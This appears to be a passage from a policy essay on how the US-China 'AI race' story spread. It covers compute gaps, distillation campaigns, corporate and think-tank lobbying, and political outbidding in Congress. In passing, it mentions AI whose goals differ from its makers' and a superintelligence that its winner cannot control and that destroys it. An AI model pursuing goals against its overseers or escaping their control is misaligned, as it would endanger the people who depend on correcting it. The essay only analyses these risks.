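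Aschenbrenner was most candid about China's progress. In 2024 he thought Chinese models at best matched those of America's second-tier companies, and he wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He asked readers to assume that a full Chinese effort would come.

He also wanted the lead because it would allow for caution. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during the most dangerous period and still be ahead, while one that was two months ahead could not. Few others took up this part of his argument. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, as ordering AI into military systems on the ground that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals differ somewhat from its makers'.

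### The 2025 Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", treats the race as a fact from its first sentence. In the epigraph, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction gives a milder reason for wanting to win, which is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

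A country that reaps fewer benefits becomes poorer and weaker, but that is not the same as being conquered. The plan's opening thus calls for dominance without Aschenbrenner's argument for needing it, and it emphasizes the promise of prosperity more than the threat of ruin. It also revives the space race comparison that the 2021 commission had rejected ("just like we won the space race"). The language of survival came from individuals such as Vance. Vance's remark is better evidence for Kaufman's second proposition, which requires a strong fear of extinction, than the opening of the official strategy is.

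The order of the three texts does not prove that one led to the next, because officials may have reached the same conclusions from the same news.

### Emphasis or inflation

It is unclear whether these writers believed what they wrote. Rosenberg (2025) points out in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* that, without knowing a speaker's intentions, it is hard to tell sincere threat emphasis from deliberate threat inflation. Historians can sometimes do so when private papers or later admissions come to light. Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, later acknowledged that warnings about communism had sometimes needed to be "clearer than truth". Donald Rumsfeld, as secretary of defense during the Iraq War, told his staff in a memo to "keep elevating the threat". Outsiders who study the AI debate must rely mostly on speeches and reports.

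A financial interest doesn't settle the question either. Lawfare noted in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Someone would do that whether they believed the thesis or had invented it to attract investors. The same is true of the technology executives who promote the race story, whom the next section discusses.

Sincere fear can also serve other purposes. Rosenberg recalls that the Eisenhower administration used Sputnik to pass a large education bill, which it named the National Defense Education Act. The 2021 commission asked Congress for a "National Defense Education Act II". Its members probably did think the country needed more engineers to compete with China, and they also knew that appealing to national defense had worked before. In 2018 the Republican congressman Ted Yoho, who had run for office to abolish foreign aid,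 backed a new agency to finance development abroad and explained that "it is all about China".

Officials may also overstate a danger without lying. Rosenberg argues that a politician or agency usually faces worse consequences for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it, so honest people have a reason to err on the high side. Rosenberg distinguishes plain misperception from both inflation and emphasis. Because a speaker's sincerity does not show whether a claim is true, it is more useful to compare the narrative with the facts than to guess at motives.

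### China competes, with far fewer chips

Computing power is where China is furthest behind. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye measured Horinger's cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper figure would give Horinger only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's database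 entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site's capacity will also be 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

One data centre from each country is a poor basis for comparing the countries, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it. National figures also show the United States ahead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks this share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

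These figures partly reflect American policy, which can change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had already brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

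Aschenbrenner expected electricity supply, which China can expand quickly, to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. So far China has enough electricity but not enough chips.

The two countries' best models are much closer together. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best with public weights anywhere. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed about as well as the best American models, but McGuire countered with a joint assessment by the American and British governments. According to the unsigned website *US vs China*, which cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the gap between the two countries' top models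 is 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Small differences in test scores can hide larger ones in difficult work. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months of research.

The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 suggested one way that China, with so few chips, could stay only months behind the United States. In September 2024, OpenAI had released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did the same. American investors had assumed that leadership in AI required enormous spending on chips. R1 cast doubt on that assumption, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value.

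Arbel and Tokson see R1 as a case of leaky knowledge. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but releasing o1 proved that the approach worked, which showed competitors where to put their effort. On their account, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew the opposite policy lesson. In a response to DeepSeek that *The three main doctrines* quotes, he wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". R1 supports the premise that all three share, that China can follow quickly. It doesn't show whether America should respond by racing harder or by giving up the idea of a lasting lead.

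The other answer is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run distillation campaigns, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A month earlier, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) had treated Kimi K3 as part of the same problem.

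Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal. Copying also goes the other way, and Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how R1 functioned. But neither point explains the use of 24,000 fake accounts. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

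The accusation fits awkwardly with the fear that China will win. A company that learns from another's outputs can follow it closely but needs something else to overtake it. China's speed in catching up is the best evidence that it is advancing, but it is also evidence that leads in AI do not last. Anyone who believes both that China can catch up quickly and that the race will have a permanent winner has to explain why catching up will stop being possible. The usual explanation is that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves.

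### Whether China is racing to AGI

A country can compete hard in AI without trying to reach AGI first. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States and China are competing over the best models, computing infrastructure, worldwide adoption, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. He expects the United States to keep its lead in the most advanced services while China spreads cheaper models and builds AI into machines. Each would lead in part of the field, a result he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity.

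*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Some Chinese companies are aiming for it, and according to *The three main doctrines*, the head of Alibaba has called AGI the company's primary objective. A company's ambition is different from a national crash programme, so a later section examines the Chinese government's own plans for evidence of one.

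The computing figures are weak evidence of whether China is racing to AGI, because a government that badly wanted AGI but could not get the chips would have small data centres, and so would a government with other priorities. The claim that China was racing in 2024, or is racing in 2026, therefore goes beyond the evidence. But America can't assume that China will stay out of a race, since the value of AGI would become clearer as AI improved. Aschenbrenner's prediction that Beijing would "wake up" is reasonable.

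### Would second place be fatal?

The 2021 commission's summary contained one sentence on the belief that AI will soon improve itself. By 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described that belief as central to the American debate over technology controls. If AI systems do most of the research, whoever has the best systems will improve them fastest, and copying last year's model will no longer help much.

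Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would produce a lasting winner. They argue that a lasting lead would require exponential improvement, whereas technologies normally show diminishing returns, and that chips and electricity would still limit the leader. The scaling laws they cite do not fully support this conclusion, because they describe how much better a model gets as developers add computing power, which says little about how quickly automated researchers would find new methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* also points out that AI agents already do an important share of AI engineering. Unlike Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors, quoted in *The three main doctrines*, that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. The release of Kimi K3 is evidence against that prediction, though it is too early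 to call it false.

Even a large AI lead might not let a country disarm a nuclear rival. James Fearon, Laitin's co-author, argues that a country could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, so hackers could not easily disrupt them. Nobody can test these arguments in advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk*, by three philosophers and political scientists, likens people who speculate about a superintelligence's abilities to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The paper also warns that a state might strike first because it mistakenly believed it was about to lose its deterrent.

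Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, titled an essay on the race "The Most Dangerous Fiction". But in a passage that *The three main doctrines* quotes, he grants that a leader might plausibly turn its advantage into a lasting global one at some point. So he disagrees with Aschenbrenner more about what is happening now than about what could happen.

Alarmed people have good reasons that do not depend on AGI. The Chinese state already uses AI to watch and repress its citizens, its armed forces are adopting the technology, and Chinese companies have taken American know-how by deceit. Each of these justifies a response, such as better cybersecurity, military AI that works, or limits on selling surveillance equipment. None shows that a country with the second-best models would lose its independence, and an American lead would not stop Chinese police from using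 the AI they already have.

The winner might also be destroyed by its own superintelligence if nobody can control it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* treats this as the new danger in an old kind of contest. And a decisive lead protects the winner permanently only if the winner uses it. Arbel and Tokson observe that America would have to conquer China, destroy its capacity for AI research or threaten it with annihilation, which few people have in mind when they talk about winning a race. Aschenbrenner proposes a gentler deal in which America, once it was clearly going to win, would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept American rules on superintelligence. He evidently thinks a country can survive coming second if America comes first.

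Chinese leaders would have to take that promise on trust. Parrack argues that as AI improves, adding computing power increasingly amounts to adding researchers, which speeds up progress. If so, the United States, with nine times as much computing power as China, is more likely to win, and the argument in *Situational Awareness* should frighten Beijing more than Washington. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement that would fix it permanently in second place.

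## The companies and think tanks that spread the race story

In Kaufman's account of Serbia, a writer spread the national legends and a politician later used them. In the AI rivalry, technology companies, investors and think tanks have spread the story of a race with China and paid for much of the organizing that turns attitudes into action. Many of them stood to gain from the policies they asked for.

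### Who started it

The fullest account of how companies and think tanks spread the race story is a May 2026 investigation by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. It draws on an apparently unpublished academic paper by the article's author, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The article dates American fear of losing an AI race to the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan. That year, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that America stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

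Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and also supports the centre where the article's author works. The same foundation funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two think tanks that the article lists among those that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. It also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article is more credible because it criticizes a story that its funder's grantees helped to spread. But a foundation worried about AI disasters would also welcome an attack on an argument the industry often uses against safety rules.

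Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, traces part of the story's success to Eric Schmidt. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she recalls that Schmidt once doubted China's prospects but began warning forcefully after the 2017 plan that China was winning. He already sat on a Pentagon advisory board, and he suggested the AI commission he later chaired. Siegel thinks his mix of public and private roles helped the idea move between companies and government. She doesn't claim that one or two people invented it, and notes that a trade war was already straining US-China relations.

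Researchers disagree about how much of the story comes from business. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that "industry-motivated actors" have been the main users of the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s and have used it to resist regulation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, attributes the framing largely to officials and pundits who see AI as a matter of national security, though it also reports the charge that the story promotes commercial interests. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* reports that company witnesses were the first to link unfettered AI to American values in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, and that some senators then took up the argument. Kaufman would expect that order, but senators choose their witnesses and may invite people to make an argument they already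 favour.

The AI case also differs from Kaufman's pattern because the people spreading the race story have often taken government jobs themselves. Transformer notes that Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior AI officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI and his colleague Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Several people behind Biden's October 2022 chip restrictions had overlapped at CSET or in the White House science office.

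### One warning, many requests

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind. Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in a publicity stunt meant to court the Chinese government.

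Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, asked the government for money as well as freedom. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter in which Scale AI wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. The release of DeepSeek's R1 that week bore this out. Scale AI also wrote that China's government was spending about ten times as much as America's on AI adoption, but gave no source.

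Wang made five requests, among them cheaper energy, government agencies "AI-ready" by 2027, and regulation by sector with tests of the most advanced models. His first request was for the government to divide its AI budget as leading companies did. According to Wang, those companies spent roughly 60 percent on computing, 30 percent on data and 10 percent on algorithms, while the government put about 90 percent into algorithms. Wang's own company, Scale, was in the data business. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) describes its network of hundreds of thousands of contractors, who label and generate material for training AI. Albergotti nevertheless calls it "a huge mistake" to dismiss such proposals as self-interested hype, because AI is too important.

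OpenAI used China to support a longer list. In March 2025 the White House was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan, and Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the company's reply, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI (2025) warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and made requests in five areas:

- **State laws.** OpenAI wanted relief from state rules on the security of advanced models, and protection from liability, for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
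- **Exports.** It wanted to keep advanced chips from China, coordinate bans on Huawei chips and win as many other countries as possible for American AI. It described these countries as a "Serviceable Addressable Market", a term from sales planning.
- **Copyright.** It asked the government to protect the right to train AI on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers could use such data freely and Americans could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
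- **Infrastructure.** It asked for tax credits, loans and government guarantees to build data centres, and warned that the money would otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese party.
- **Government use.** It wanted agencies to approve and buy AI tools much faster, since China had ambitious targets for AI in its own administration and armed forces.

The connection to China is reasonable in some of these areas. American courts can't easily stop a developer in Beijing from training on American books. But authors and publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, and the company offered little evidence that losing the lawsuits would decide the race. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that America still led and that R1 reasoned no better than several American models.

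Companies have also used the race story to oppose particular laws. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

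Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The veto can't be attributed entirely to the China argument, because opponents also made ordinary economic arguments about innovation, as Responsible Statecraft acknowledges. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings. According to Responsible Statecraft, appeals to national security work better in Washington. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that when he mentions China, policymakers there stop talking about regulation and start talking about beating the Chinese. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". These are the impressions of experienced people, but nobody has compared similar bills debated with and without appeals to competition with China.

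### Anthropic and Nvidia

Anthropic and Nvidia both say that America must stay ahead of China, but they have asked the government for opposite policies. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced chips worldwide, even to friendly countries such as Mexico, Poland and Switzerland. Nvidia had more than 80 percent of the market for those chips. Its vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "misguided" and accused the administration of undermining America's leadership (Fortune, 2025).

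Anthropic endorsed the AI Diffusion Rule and wanted to extend it, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA CEO Huang Backs AI Diffusion Rule Repeal, Calls It 'A Failure'*. In its reply to the White House that March, Anthropic (2025) set out to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership" in AI. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) noted that Anthropic asked for tighter controls and named Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip on sale in China. An Nvidia spokesperson replied to Anthropic that "American firms should focus on innovation and rise to the challenge".

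There is a real question about whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, thinks the chips would mainly make Chinese AI stronger, and said that selling them was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Still, Anthropic's and Nvidia's positions suit their businesses. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, while Nvidia sells chips and would like Chinese developers as customers.

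The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won contracts. The Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though it might have risen without their pressure.

A company's belief in the race is therefore a poor guide to which policy it will support, and its products are a much better one. This is a problem for symbolic politics theory, because when both sides of the argument over chip sales can use the same symbol, its power cannot explain which side wins. It may explain why both sides use the symbol, and why proposals that nobody can present as a way to beat China get less attention.

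### What the think tanks argue, and who pays

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes an unusually direct case for supremacy in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). It argues that AI will change war, state power, genetic engineering and catastrophic risk, and that China is a bad partner in all four areas. It cites China's surveillance systems, history of reproductive control and what it calls a "deficient safety culture". It rates the chance of cooperation as low or negligible in the first three areas and medium-low on catastrophic risks.

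From this CNAS concludes that even near-equality with China would be dangerous, because competition would lead both countries to lower their ethical standards. It recommends "decisive technical superiority", a fund to help democracies develop their own AI tools for government, and continued work on norms for military AI. It also wants American diplomats to talk less about risk, because it says such talk puts off developing countries. But if Chinese developers are careless, a large American lead would not make them more careful, and an accident in a country that is behind could still spread. CNAS answers that more of the world would be using American AI by then.

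CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* says that many decision-makers in both countries see themselves as locked in a struggle for AI advantage. It cites the 2021 commission's report and an earlier CNAS report, so both sources for its claim about Chinese leaders are American. The web version doesn't name a sponsor.

RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, supplied part of the case for restricting chips. Amodei credited a RAND draft for what he called an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then accept liberal democracy and share in the economic benefits, or face a stronger army. The strategy requires the allies to hurry, although Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND might suggest that concern about catastrophe was behind the idea.

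Schmidt funds the Special Competitive Studies Project, which continues the work of his commission. Responsible Statecraft offers a hostile summary of the message from this and similar groups: build AI first and worry about the consequences later. In 2023 Schmidt also founded White Stork, a company developing AI attack drones for Ukraine, so he has a commercial interest in military AI as well as a long-standing policy view.

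Think tanks also give companies an audience. In April 2025 Wang (2025) told a House committee about the steps needed "to stay ahead of China". Three weeks later CSIS hosted him for a public conversation, published as *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (CSIS, 2025). Within four months, he had taken his message to newspaper readers, Congress and a think tank.

Other researchers reject the race frame or a large part of it. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs published an analysis by Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, with the subtitle "The race that isn't one". He wrote it under a cooperation agreement with Austria's defence ministry, so military backing does not always lead to calls for a race, though Austria has no leading AI company to protect. In written testimony to the House committee on China in 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made the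 narrower point that "the United States would hold the decisive advantage" if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the private research firm Rhodium Group, accepts that the stakes are high but rejects what it calls a "mythos" in Washington that America can "lock in" its lead through chip design, cloud services and the best models. It objects to the assumption that other governments will readily give up some sovereignty for American technology. To test the idea, it compares the strengths of the United States and other rich democracies with China's and imagines what winning or losing would look like in 2035.

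### Political funds and paid influencers

In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can take unlimited donations to campaign independently of candidates). Its stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". By November 2026, Brockman, his wife, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given it $125 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the super PAC's main opponent, which wants safety rules for AI.

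Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for the midterm elections. Leading the Future had given $20 million to a fund that targets Democratic voters and $20 million to one that targets Republicans. The first fund praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and the second called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's money also went to separate funds for the two parties. Many of the advertisements on both sides did not mention AI.

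This is poor evidence of hostile mobilization. In Kaufman's account, leaders win followers by invoking the enemy, but these donors mostly promoted candidates using whatever themes local voters already liked. Koltai points to polls showing that both parties' voters distrust AI, which would explain their silence about AI. The donors may be buying access to politicians so that they can later make the China argument in private.

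Paid influencers came closer to Kaufman's description. In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, was secretly paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. The campaign encouraged them to discuss dangers to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

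Other paid posts argued for selling China the chips. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) came from the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies. Its investigator, Philip Dowdell, noticed that links in thousands of posts passed through the same tracking address, which he connected to the marketing firm Urban Legend. He found more than 80 influencers who had probably received money to share articles on AI. One article praised the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a "move to ensure American AI dominance". Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement, and it named Build American AI. The tracking links identify the firm that ran the campaigns but not the clients who paid for them, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

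### Whether they believe it

In *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published on 10 June, the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online presented the Wired story as proof that Americans were hyping a "China AI Threat". The same day, OpenAI's evidence of covert Chinese propaganda was in the news. OpenAI said in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts belonging to a network of Chinese origin that was campaigning against American data centres. The users, whom OpenAI linked to a Chinese government contractor, had made comic strips about electricity prices, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Accounts that were probably fake then posted the comics on X beside links to real news stories.

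OpenAI needs data centres, so the warning served its interests. It was also specific, and it gave some support to the head of the American Edge Project, who had accused China of a coordinated push against data centres that spring. But it did not show that Americans who oppose data centres got the idea from China.

Outsiders have trouble checking such a finding because only OpenAI can see its users' accounts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats. Those groups all had privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competitive policies. The comparison is a good reason to ask companies for their data, but it can't show that a particular warning is false.

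Private statements would be better evidence of sincerity. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is the most damaging evidence in the investigation, but it is an official's judgment of Altman's motives, and Altman may have believed a bad rumour. Internal messages could settle the matter. Siegel reads old emails between Altman and Elon Musk as showing that both sincerely feared superintelligence when they founded OpenAI. No similar messages about China appear to have come out.

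Statements against a company's interest also help show what its leaders believe. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, wants to sell American technology widely, but she told Axios's audience that her most advanced chips "should be export controlled". That probably reflects a real belief, though she had little to lose by saying it because the law already restricted those chips.

Companies' actions often reveal more than their statements. Meta paid for warnings that regulation would help China while publishing its own advanced models for anyone to download, including Chinese developers. An executive who thought that Chinese access to powerful AI endangered the country would find these releases hard to justify, unlike one who thought that America wins when the world builds on American models, as OpenAI argued in its submission in support of open models. To know which view Meta's executives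 held, one would need to know whether they discussed Chinese users before releasing the models, and what they decided to do about them.

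## How American politicians compete to be tougher on China

Companies and think tanks can spread the race story, but politicians decide whether to base laws on it. Elite outbidding gives politicians their own reason to repeat the story, because an opponent may call them soft on China if they don't. American politicians do attack one another as weak on China, but there is much less evidence that these attacks have made AI policy steadily tougher on China.

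### From ethnic parties to China policy

Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle set out the idea of outbidding in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), where they tried to explain why democracy kept failing in newly independent countries with several ethnic groups. At independence, a broad coalition often governed and stayed together by being vague about ethnic questions. Ambitious politicians outside it raised those questions and accused its leaders of betraying their own ethnic groups. The leaders then had to match their rivals' demands or lose their followers.

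Donald Horowitz explained in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) why this competition tends to push parties toward the extreme. A party that moves to an extreme normally loses voters in the centre to its opponents. But where people vote only for parties of their own ethnic group, a party can win few voters in the centre, and its main threat is a rival party from the same group that makes larger demands.

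Sri Lanka is a standard example of outbidding. In 1956 S.W.R.D. Bandaranaike won office by promising to make Sinhala the only official language. The governing party had earlier favoured both Sinhala and Tamil, but it too adopted the Sinhala-only position before the vote. A year later Bandaranaike agreed to give the Tamil minority some regional self-government. The party he had defeated organized a march in protest, Buddhist monks protested at his home, and in 1958 he abandoned the agreement.

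Later researchers found that institutions can restrain outbidding. Kanchan Chandra argued in *Ethnic Parties and Democratic Stability* (2005) that Indian parties often moved back toward the centre because Indian institutions recognize several overlapping identities, which lets parties seek allies beyond any one group. Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary studied Northern Ireland after the 1998 peace agreement, which guaranteed both communities a share in government. Voters left the moderate parties for the Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin, yet both softened their policies. Voters seem to have wanted a tough negotiator inside the shared government.

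Horowitz was writing about ethnic parties, and only part of his reasoning applies to American policy on China. No large group of American voters rewards a candidate for being gentle with Beijing, so most attacks come from rivals who want a tougher policy. But an American who finds one party's China policy excessive can vote for the other, and companies that sell to China lobby against restrictions. The president also has to negotiate with Beijing, and so has a reason for restraint that members of Congress lack.

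### An illustration with two candidates

In an illustration with invented numbers, two candidates start level, both favouring what they privately consider sound policy on China. Points stand for all political support, including votes, donations and endorsements, so both candidates can lose them at once. The tougher candidate gains 3 points and the softer one loses 3. A candidate also loses points for going beyond sound policy, since doing so may raise costs for business or anger allies. The total loss is 0.5 points for one step too far, 2 for two steps and 6 for three.

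| Where both candidates stand | Result for each | Result for one who goes a step further alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sound policy | 0 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| One step beyond | −0.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Two steps beyond | −2 | 3 − 6 = −3 |

From sound policy, either candidate gains by taking one step. The other would score −3 by staying behind and does best by going two steps, which leads the first candidate to do the same. Both stop there, because a third step would lower a candidate's score from −2 to −3, retreating one step would lower it to −3.5, and retreating all the way would lower it to −3. Each candidate is now 2 points worse off than at the start, and neither is ahead. Both would prefer a truce at sound policy, but either could gain by breaking it.

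If the reward and the penalty are only 0.4 points, a candidate who takes the first step loses 0.5 points and gains 0.4, so neither candidate takes it. Outbidding therefore depends on an audience that cares enough, whether the general public, the activists who vote in primaries or a few large donors.

Tough talk on China does not by itself show that politicians are outbidding each other, since the parties may simply agree or be responding sincerely to events. If they were outbidding each other, one side would take a position, the other would go further and call the first weak, and the first would then go further still, without any important new information in between. Politicians in close contests would move most. If the parties agreed, they would settle on about the same position and sponsor the same bills. If they were responding sincerely to events, their positions would shift after new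 information, in safe seats as well as close ones, and would soften when the news was reassuring. The explanations can overlap, because an alarming event gives a politician both a reason to be tougher and a chance to embarrass a rival.

### What researchers have measured in Congress

The quantitative studies of Congress cover China policy as a whole, and none isolates AI.

Congress has paid more attention to China. *Studying the narrative of US policy towards China* (Zhang and Wang, 2023) counted 1,504 bills about China in the congressional record from 2017 to the start of 2023, after removing amendments and irrelevant bills. The number rose from 166 in the first two-year Congress to 480 in the second and 858 in the third. *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations* (Chivvis and Miller, 2023, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) used a different count and found a sixfold rise between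 2013 and 2021. Mentions of China in the annual defence act rose from 32 in the 2018 act to 268 in the 2023 act.

These counts show attention to China rather than attempts to outbid rivals, since most bills never reach a vote and a member may introduce one mainly to announce it. The sponsors' parties are more informative. Zhang and Wang found that Republicans introduced on average 2.4 times as many China bills as Democrats. In 2025 Republicans introduced 188 and Democrats 46, according to figures for the two chambers in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. If the parties were trying to outdo each other by introducing bills, Democrats should have been catching up. Republicans may instead be competing with other Republicans, because they face them in primaries.

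Chivvis and Miller also spoke informally with congressional staff from both parties, which gives them better evidence about motives. They found moderates "on the back foot", worried that voters would see any attempt at restraint as weak or un-American. One staffer said that a member's toughness on China had become a proxy for how the member saw America's role in the world. Chivvis and Miller caution that they had to rely on public statements, and that members who say little may not share the views of outspoken ones.

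Spending on American forces in the Pacific is a rough test of whether demands keep rising. Congress has funded the Pacific Deterrence Initiative since the 2021 defence act and has repeatedly authorized more than the Pentagon requested. The excess grew from $2 billion in the 2022 act to $5.4 billion in the 2023 act, then shrank to $600 million in the 2024 package as it stood when Chivvis and Miller wrote. That version also cut the total from $11.5 billion to $9.7 billion.

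A 2022 bill on Taiwan also became milder as it advanced. The Taiwan Policy Act would have imposed automatic sanctions on China after an attack and given Taiwan $6 billion more for defence. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, warned in committee that its provocative changes "may irritate the Chinese and accelerate their preparation for military action". Mitt Romney, a Republican, had similar worries. The committee approved the bill 17 to 5. Congress later passed a revised version but did not fund its $2 billion in grants. The senators' open objections may have had some effect.

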